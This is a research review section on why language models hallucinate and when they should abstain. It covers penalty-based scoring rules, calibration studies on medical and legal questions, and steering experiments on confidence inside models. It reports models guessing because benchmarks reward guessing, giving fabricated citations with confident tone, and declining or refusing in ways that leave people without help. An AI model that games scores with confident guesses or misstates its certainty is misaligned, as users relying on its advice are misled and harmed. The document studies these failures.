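They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column, calculated from their results, shows what each model would have scored per 100 questions if every wrong answer had lost it one point.

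| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

The model o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained more, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

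The proof establishes that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. Kalai and colleagues explain chatbots' behaviour by adding that developers choose data, designs and finished models partly by their test scores. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training otherwise identical models under different marking schemes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating the two by experiment. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains even though this lowers its score, so the incentive to guess does not decide everything.

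Tests may not be the only source of pressure to guess. Developers often train a model on scores from a second model, which has learned to predict which replies human raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and the second model learns the same preference. For advice, this may matter more than the tests, because it rewards an assured tone as well as the guess.

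### A scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold $t$ and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering beats abstaining when its average score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. Expanding and cancelling the $pt$ terms leaves $p > t$, so the model does best by answering only when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2) and 90% to 9 points. A threshold of zero carries no penalty, which makes the rule ordinary accuracy.

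In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should refuse to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents his rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and $c$ for a refusal. The classifier should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds $1-c$. If the penalty for a refusal is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty for a wrong answer should be stated in the question, and that developers should apply this to the well-known benchmarks instead of creating more specialist hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the marking scheme. Stating it allows one model to do well under every scheme, by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and declining to answer more often when the penalty is high.

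They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models adjusted even less on harder science questions and school mathematics, where they kept answering almost everything as the penalties rose. Telling a model the penalty for an error therefore does not ensure that it acts on it. Other researchers have tested a separate remedy, which is to train models with such penalties.

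### Is guessing built into the models?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most current chatbots, only continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of what it does not know. They take a low probability to mean that similar wording was rare in the training text, not that the model is unsure of a fact. If they are right, better marking could change how answers sound but could not give the model a basis for deciding when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

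OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the original paper, had already argued that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". But that system is more like the Licensing Oracle than a chatbot, and it doesn't show that training could make a general adviser equally reliable.

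Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument that a transformer cannot withhold an answer is weak, because "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. They accept that a model can learn to produce such replies as a pattern, so the disagreement is over whether models tend to decline the questions they would get wrong. Researchers can measure that. If a model's probabilities are usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, those probabilities can help it decide when to abstain, whether or not anyone calls them knowledge.

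The success of the Licensing Oracle, an outside check, does not show that every internal signal fails. The oracle also needs the relevant facts to be written down in advance. It could use a legal database to confirm that a case exists, but no database lists what a particular person with dizzy spells should do tonight.

### When an adviser should decline

A test-setter can choose any penalty, but the penalty for bad advice is what happens to the person who follows it. Let $b$ be the benefit of a right answer, $h$ the harm from a wrong one and $a$ the value of abstaining, all measured from the person's position before asking. The average value of answering is $pb - (1-p)h$, and the adviser should answer only if this exceeds $a$:

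$$pb - (1-p)h > a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h+a}{b+h}$$

Kalai and colleagues' rule is the special case in which a right answer is worth 1 and abstaining is worth nothing.

In this example, a right answer to a question about a drug dose is worth 1 unit and a wrong one does 9 units of harm. The table shows how the threshold for answering depends on what happens if the model declines, and whether the model should answer when it is 85% likely to be right. At that probability, answering has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9, or −0.5.

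| After the model declines, the person ... | Value of abstaining | Threshold | Best choice at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| is no better or worse off | 0 | 0.90 | Decline |
| goes to a good source, such as a pharmacist | 0.2 | 0.92 | Decline |
| is left without help | −1 | 0.80 | Answer |

In the last row, answering does more harm than good on average, but the model should still answer because leaving the person without help is worse. If declining did as much damage as a wrong answer ($a = -9$), the threshold would fall to zero and the model should always answer. This is why Wu and colleagues' imaginary adviser that did nothing performed so badly on their medical cases. If declining instead sends the person to someone who will certainly give the right answer with no drawbacks, then $a$ equals $b$, the threshold is 1, and the model should never answer.

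A chatbot seldom knows these values. The harm depends on what the person intends to do, and the man who replaced his table salt with bromide may never have mentioned that he planned to eat it. The value of declining depends on whether the person has anywhere else to go. A lawyer with access to Westlaw does, but Felicity Harber, who represented herself before a tax tribunal, may not have. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users.

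Misjudging the harm can change the threshold considerably. With $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, a harm of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a harm of 9 gives 90% and a harm of 99 gives 99%. A chatbot that assumed a harm of 9 when the true harm was 99 would wrongly give every answer it held with between 90% and 99% confidence, however accurate that confidence was.

Some developers may prefer a rule that needs no estimate of harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two. One sets a maximum error rate for the questions a system answers and has it answer as many as it can within that limit. The other sets a minimum share of questions the system must answer and makes the error rate on those answers as low as possible. Either is easier to audit than a guess about harm, but both apply one limit to everyone, even though people's alternatives to the system's advice can be very different.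 *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of abstention methods that similarly argues researchers should judge abstention by users' values and the setting as well as by technical performance.

The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which does not fit triage. Suppose a patient's symptoms have a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being an emergency. A needless trip to hospital does 1 unit of harm, and missing the emergency does 100. "Stay at home" is the answer most likely to be right, but it does 10 units of harm on average, compared with 0.9 for "go to hospital". An adviser should therefore recommend the hospital, even though the trip will probably be unnecessary. A model could estimate these probabilities correctly and still give dangerous advice if it based its recommendation only on the most likely outcome.

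### When asking is better

A model can do more than answer or decline. Suppose someone writes that a customer has not paid a contract debt and asks how long they have to sue. The limit differs between England and Scotland, and they don't say where they are. The model sees a 70% chance that the person is in England and is 98% likely to state either country's rule correctly. If it answers "six years", the English limit, it has about a 69% chance of being right. With the same values as before ($b = 1$, $h = 9$, $a = 0$), that answer is worth about −2.1, so declining is better than giving it.

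Asking "Which country are you in?" is better still. Once the person replies, the model is 98% likely to be right, so the expected value of its answer is 0.98 − 0.02 × 9, or 0.80. Subtracting 0.1 for the extra time and irritation would still leave 0.70. In general, asking is the best choice if the reply could change what the model does next and the expected gain exceeds the harm from waiting. Asking doesn't help if the person closes the chat without replying, or if the model lacks the knowledge to answer even with the reply.

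Waiting can also do too much harm. A man with crushing chest pain should hear that he needs an ambulance before anyone asks about his medical history. In less urgent cases, a conditional answer can avoid the delay. "Six years in England, five in Scotland" gives the person with the debt both rules. Many free-text replies in the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues were similarly conditional, with advice that depended on a glucose or ketone reading.

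Kalai and colleagues' formal model leaves most of this out. It sorts replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", and they acknowledge that it does not cover hedging, clarifying questions or context missing from the prompt. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but the model interprets the question as being about mobiles. A benchmark that followed their proposal exactly would reward a model for declining the debt question, but not for asking which country's law applied.

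### Limits of the threshold

Of 1,000 answers that a perfectly calibrated model gives at 90% confidence, 100 will be wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the 900 benefits and 100 harms cancel out. But they fall on different people, so a patient who takes the wrong dose gains nothing from the 900 who took the right one.

The rule also assumes that $p$ is correct. Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The model in the earlier worked example gave 80 answers at 95% confidence, and only 64 were right. With a threshold of 90%, it would give all 80 and, if its confidence were accurate, could expect to gain 40 units. Instead, it would gain 64 units from the right answers and lose 144 from the 16 wrong ones, a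 net loss of 80, whereas declining every question would score zero.

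## Tests of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A fixed confidence threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated. Researchers often test calibration with medical examination questions, because each has one official answer and software can mark thousands of them.

### Medical examination questions

Boie and colleagues randomly drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large bank of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Six models answered all 2,000 and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table averages the results across specialties. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

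| Model | Right | Wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy and fifth for calibration, so a more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. The gap between the two best-calibrated models means little, because each figure averages 20 ECEs, one per specialty, and with only 100 questions in each, chance alone produces some error. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence might get 87 right in one specialty and 92 in another. ECE counts both as miscalibration, so the model's average ECE would be about 0.024.

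The differences between specialties were larger. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy may explain most of this gap, since the models were also most accurate on the first and least accurate on the second. If a model reports 98% confidence on almost every question, its ECE is roughly 98% minus its accuracy, so its ECE will be highest on the hardest subject even though its stated confidence barely changes.

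Boie and colleagues suggest that the official answers may also be more debatable in some subjects. A model that disagrees with a doubtful answer key looks overconfident even if its answer is defensible. The researchers did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

### Does an ECE of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

An ECE of 0.10 does not imply that a model makes confident errors, although Boie and colleagues write that it translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A model that is always right and always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no errors. A model that is right half the time and always reports 60% has the same ECE, but few people would call its errors confident.

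The claim is partly right for a model that is overconfident throughout. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so if it exceeds accuracy by 10 points on average, accuracy is at most 90% and at least one answer in ten is wrong. How many of those errors count as confident depends on the threshold and on how the model's ratings are distributed. Gemini 2.5 had an ECE of 0.094 and got 9.6% of its answers wrong, so the claim would require nearly all of its errors to be confident. That may be true if it rated almost everything close to 100, but it cannot be established from the ECE alone.

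Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) and the rate of confident errors on the same answers, which allows a direct check. They counted an error as confident if the model gave it at least 80% confidence. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.119 and made confident errors 18.0% of the time, as the claim would predict. But when they removed the correct option from each question, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.600 and a confident error rate of 18.6%, far below 60%.

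### When the right option is missing

The table sets the ordinary questions beside the altered ones, where choosing "insufficient information" counted as abstaining.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary questions** | | | | |
| Right | 82.8% | 78.4% | 70.6% | 49.8% |
| Average confidence | 80.9% | 90.9% | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| ECE | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.489 |
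| Confident errors | 3.4% | 18.0% | 24.8% | 49.8% |
| **Right option removed** | | | | |
| Abstained | 19.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 23.8% |
| Average confidence | 69.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| ECE | 0.600 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.760 |
| Confident errors | 18.6% | 42.8% | 42.4% | 76.0% |

The table omits a fifth model, Llama 3, because its published figures for the altered questions include more confident errors than errors.

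GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, if anything slightly underconfident. On the altered questions, its average confidence fell by 12 points, while GPT-4o's fell by less than 5. GPT-5's ratings therefore reflected more of the difficulty, even though it abstained less often.

If a hospital's software withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, it would catch about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers on the altered questions but only 31% of GPT-4o's. Someone who saw only the chosen option, without the confidence ratings, would have done better with GPT-4o. On ordinary questions, the software would probably also withhold many of GPT-5's right answers, because the model's confidence there averaged barely 81%.

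GPT-5's ECE on the altered questions is also larger than the 50-point gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, which can happen only if GPT-5 was underconfident on some correct answers. Since "insufficient information" was the only right answer, GPT-5 must sometimes have chosen it and given it a low rating. It may have been rating its confidence in a diagnosis instead of its confidence that it should abstain, but ECE counts the low rating as miscalibration either way.

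Some failures to abstain may also be due to the wording of the abstention option. The questions still included all the clinical details, so "none of these" would have been more accurate. A more direct test of how a model handles missing facts would delete a fever or a scan result from the question, keep all the answer options, and check whether the model asks for the missing information.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the ordinary questions. In the strongest warning, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. Average confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points, which they interpret as a failure to account for uncertainty. But the questions were still complete, so a model that stayed confident may have correctly judged that nothing was missing.

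The warning did reduce confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini, although accuracy barely changed. Small reductions in confidence had moved some wrong answers below the 80% threshold. The drop would help only someone who sees the confidence rating and treats 75% differently from 85%.

### Token probabilities as an alternative

A model's output probabilities can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing examination. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability the model had assigned to its chosen letter, known as a token probability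 because models generate text in units called tokens.

The models' confidence ratings were nearly all above 80 and came in multiples of five. Their AUROC, which measures how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the ratings for every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87.

GPT-4o, which answered 89% of the questions correctly, illustrates the practical difference. For each measure, Bentegeac and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The last two columns, derived from their results, show what would happen if GPT-4o declined every question where it scored below the cut-off.

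| Measure for GPT-4o | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off | Questions declined | Wrong answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 79% | 38% | 26% |
| Token probability | 98% | 66% | 28% | 13% |

With token probabilities, GPT-4o would decline fewer questions and still give half as many wrong answers. The researchers apparently used the same answers to choose the cut-offs and to test them, which makes both measures look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

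Token probabilities were not accurate percentages either. The best cut-off for GPT-4o rounded to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 99% counted as doubtful. The probabilities ranked answers usefully, but a developer would have to convert them before presenting them as the chance that an answer is right.

These results come from models available in 2024. The method requires token probabilities, which developers do not always release. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain the probabilities for GPT-5. The method also suits multiple-choice examinations particularly well, because each answer is a single letter.

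### Early results on legal questions

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues put more than 200,000 queries about American federal court cases to each of four models that are now several generations old. They estimated confidence by sampling ten answers to a question, rather than asking the model for a rating, and treated more consistent answers as a sign of greater confidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

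PaLM 2's low ECE did not make it a safe source. When the researchers asked it for the citations of federal appeals court cases, it got virtually every one wrong, yet its ECE on that task was 0.004. Its answers must have differed almost every time, so its measured confidence was near zero, as was its accuracy. Someone who asked only once would have seen a precise-looking citation, with no sign that the answers varied.

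When GPT-4 was asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, it was wrong about 80% of the time. Its ECE was roughly 0.45, which implies an average confidence of about 65%, so it must often have repeated the same wrong name. Dahl and colleagues found that the models overused the names of prominent judges. Asking the same question again would have exposed many of PaLM 2's invented citations, but it would have made some of GPT-4's mistakes look more credible.

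Calibration was also worse for lower courts than for the Supreme Court. Lower courts matter more to most people with a legal problem, because their cases will never reach the Supreme Court.

Researchers need to read a refusal before counting it as caution, as one of the study's tests shows. The researchers asked the models about dissenting opinions by Supreme Court justices who had not dissented. PaLM 2 accepted the false assumption 99% of the time and GPT-4 69%, while Llama 2 never did. But Llama 2 often rejected the question by claiming that a real case or justice did not exist. The researchers counted these answers as successes, although a user would have learned something false.

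### Abstention in law, health and business

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. Unlike a confidence rating, a refusal is visible to anyone using a chatbot. The researchers gave 36 models, without search tools, 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. The prompt told the models to say when they did not know the answer, because that was better than giving a wrong one.

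The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A wrong answer loses one point, while declining or giving a partly correct answer loses none. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

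Scores have since risen a great deal. On the original questions, the highest accuracy rose from 39% in the 2025 paper to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first. The company then released a revised set of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new set than on the original, so easier questions cannot explain the rise in net score from 4.8 to 54.

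The table converts some of the published scores into answers per 100 questions. The last column shows the score for the same answers when each wrong one loses nine points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score with a nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | −406 |
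| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | −245 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | −181 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | about 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly on the revised set, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini would be the better choice even if a wrong answer did only slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer did good. With the nine-point penalty for wrong answers, Gemini is the only model in the table that scores better than it would by declining every question. This comparison is a little unfair to the other models, which might have abstained more if the prompt had mentioned the penalty.

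A model can also abstain more often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised set, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered about half or more.

The hallucination rate itself is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all the answers that were not fully right:

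$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

GPT-5's rate of 81% in 2025 therefore means that, of the questions it did not get right, it answered 81% wrongly instead of declining. It does not mean that 81% of all its answers were false. The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong and 25 declined has a rate of 25 out of 50, or 50%. If it learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

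Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its overall ranking of models, weighting accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. For the model with 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 declined, replacing a refusal with a right answer would add about 0.05 points to the overall score, and replacing it with a wrong one would subtract 0.10. Guessing would therefore raise its expected score only if it had more than about a two-thirds chance of being right, whereas any guess was worth making on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

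In the 2025 test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a good overall score is a poor basis for choosing a model for legal or medical advice. The company's current chart adjusts the scores within each field, so readers can use it to see which model leads in law, but not whether models perform better in law than in medicine.

The questions also differ from requests for advice. One is which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case, and another is which Privy Council case of 2020 concerned remoteness of damage in contract law. Declining to answer the first shows that a model can recognise when it lacks an obscure fact, but not that it would recognise when a tenant's question leaves out the kind of tenancy or when a familiar rule has an exception.

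OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour related models. A language model also marks the answers. It counts a reply as declined if the tested model says it doesn't know, even if that model then suggests two possible answers. This leniency towards hedging is reasonable, but a reader may still act on one of the suggestions.

### From examination answers to advice

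Multiple-choice questions make confidence easy to measure partly because they list the possible answers, one of which is normally right. This also removes much of the difficulty of giving advice. A person who describes a headache to a chatbot supplies no such list, and the model may never consider the dangerous cause. A model that is highly confident in the best of four options might not have thought of that option unaided.

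Advice also contains several statements, and one confidence rating cannot describe them all. Suppose a reply names a likely condition, a drug, a dose, a warning sign and a time to seek help. If each part independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole reply has about a 77% chance of being right. A 95% rating could therefore be well calibrated for each part but too high for the whole reply. The parts also differ in importance, since an error in the dose may do more harm than an error in the name of the condition.

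Even with fixed options, the way researchers ask a question can change a model's answer. Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, gave four models 237 questions from China's nursing licensing examination. The models first chose an answer, then had to explain every option before choosing again. Each model changed its answer on at least 13% of the questions. A confidence rating collected in one format may therefore apply to an answer the model would not have given in another.

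Good calibration on examinations may also disappear when the task gets harder. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* notes that models which rival doctors on examination questions have done less well in simulated medical scenarios and at making recommendations for real emergency-room patients. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if it is right 90% of the time on an examination, but its ECE rises to 0.30 if its accuracy falls to 60% in conversation.

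Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to real advice in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports, such as exactly where in the body a finding is. Three older models answered in plain language and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another language model marked the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them. The marking model agreed with the radiologists' final verdict 90.5% of the time.

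The answers were accurate for 98.1% of questions about terminology but only 82.3% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was. In all, 131 answers contained clinically significant errors. GPT-4o mini gave a confidence rating of 8 or higher to 93.8% of its answers with these errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.5%, and Grok 4 to 100%.

These percentages show that the models often gave high ratings to answers with serious errors. They don't measure how well the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which also depends on how the models rated their right answers. A rating below 8 would be a useful warning if Claude rated 95% of its right answers at 8 or higher, but the ratings would be almost useless to a patient if it rated only 60% of them that high.

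## Experiments on confidence signals inside the model

On medical examination questions, models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did, so the probabilities contained some information about likely errors that the stated confidence left out. Other experiments have examined how far this kind of signal extends and whether a model uses it when it can decline to answer.

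### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities of three early models were poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested larger models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and found good calibration on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as each option was labelled with a letter.

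For open questions, researchers had a model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model assigned to A as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With examples, answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer. Showing the model several of its own attempts at the question also helped, but less for long answers such as computer programs, which are closer in length to advice.

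The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, the researchers collected 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions, first after training on trivia only and then after training on every task listed except the word problems.

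| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Short computer programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The ability to rank questions partly carried over to new tasks, but calibration often did not. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident elsewhere, and on the last-word task it gave low scores to almost everything. Training on four tasks made it overconfident on the word problems instead. A developer who checked a model's self-knowledge on trivia could not assume it would hold for questions about tenancy law.

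When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", the models' accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The later tests with missing diagnoses and missing case summaries found a similar tendency in newer models.

A model's prediction that it will answer correctly may reflect how hard the question is for any model rather than what this model knows. To separate the two, the researchers compared two models of the same size with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's predictions averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's predictions averaged 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model A got right. The predictions therefore reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but the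 difference was only five to seven percentage points.

Most of these models were trained only to continue text. One was also trained on human feedback, as chatbots are. It looked badly calibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. Its probabilities had become too extreme, but they still carried information about which answers were right.

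### Does confidence decide whether a model abstains?

A signal that predicts errors can help prevent them only if something acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their own confidence when they choose between answering and abstaining. The team, from Google DeepMind and Princeton, used four-option multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, the factual test that Kalai and colleagues also used. The main analysis covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

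In the first phase the models had to pick an answer, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers used 1,000 other questions to rescale them, dividing the raw scores by 4.1. If only two options were plausible, this would turn a probability of 98% into 72%. They report an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90 after rescaling. Their supplement gives a much lower AUROC, 0.746, for the 1,000 questions in the experiment itself. The difference is too large to be chance, and the lower figure is safer to rely on because the later phases build on the answers it covers. GPT-4o's stated confidence on the same questions had an AUROC of 0.546, barely above chance.

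The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase, when abstaining was impossible, helped to predict which ones. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or the question's topic and wording.

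So abstention depended only loosely on confidence. The table compares GPT-4o's results with two calculated alternatives that decline the same number of questions. The last row was computed assuming that the confidence of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.746.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7 | 36.3 | 0 |
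| GPT-4o's own choices | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 |
| Declining at random | 27.6 | 15.8 | 56.6 |
| Declining the least confident answers | about 36 | about 8 | 56.6 |

GPT-4o did only slightly better than random abstention. A simple program that used GPT-4o's first-phase probabilities to withhold the model's least confident answers would have let through fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

The third phase tested cause and effect in Gemma, because the researchers could alter its activations, which they could not do with GPT-4o. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 on which the two were close. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first gave a vector, a list of numbers pointing from low confidence towards high. They then added it to the activations while Gemma processed 500 other questions:

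$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

Here $r$ stands for the activations at one layer of the network, $v$ for the vector, scaled to 3% of the activations' size, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, from −2 to 2. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attributed about 67% of the effect to probability moving between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

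The results show that an adjustable signal inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that signal represents doubt about the answer. The researchers picked the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the vector must partly encode the inclination to abstain. They reply that a vector should come from the setting where it will be applied, which is standard practice but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

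Abstaining more also did little to make Gemma more reliable, because it did not get much better at abstaining on the questions it would have answered wrongly. Moving from the strongest high-confidence push to the strongest low-confidence one removed about 29 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about 30 right ones.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the threshold and its first-phase confidence affected abstention nearly equally (1.03 and 1.09 on a standardised scale). However, it followed the instruction imprecisely. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. DeepSeek came much closer, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about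 76%.

Gemma barely responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma's abstentions tracked both the threshold and its earlier confidence. The model itself had not changed, so its failure to abstain under the first prompt does not show that it lacked a confidence signal.

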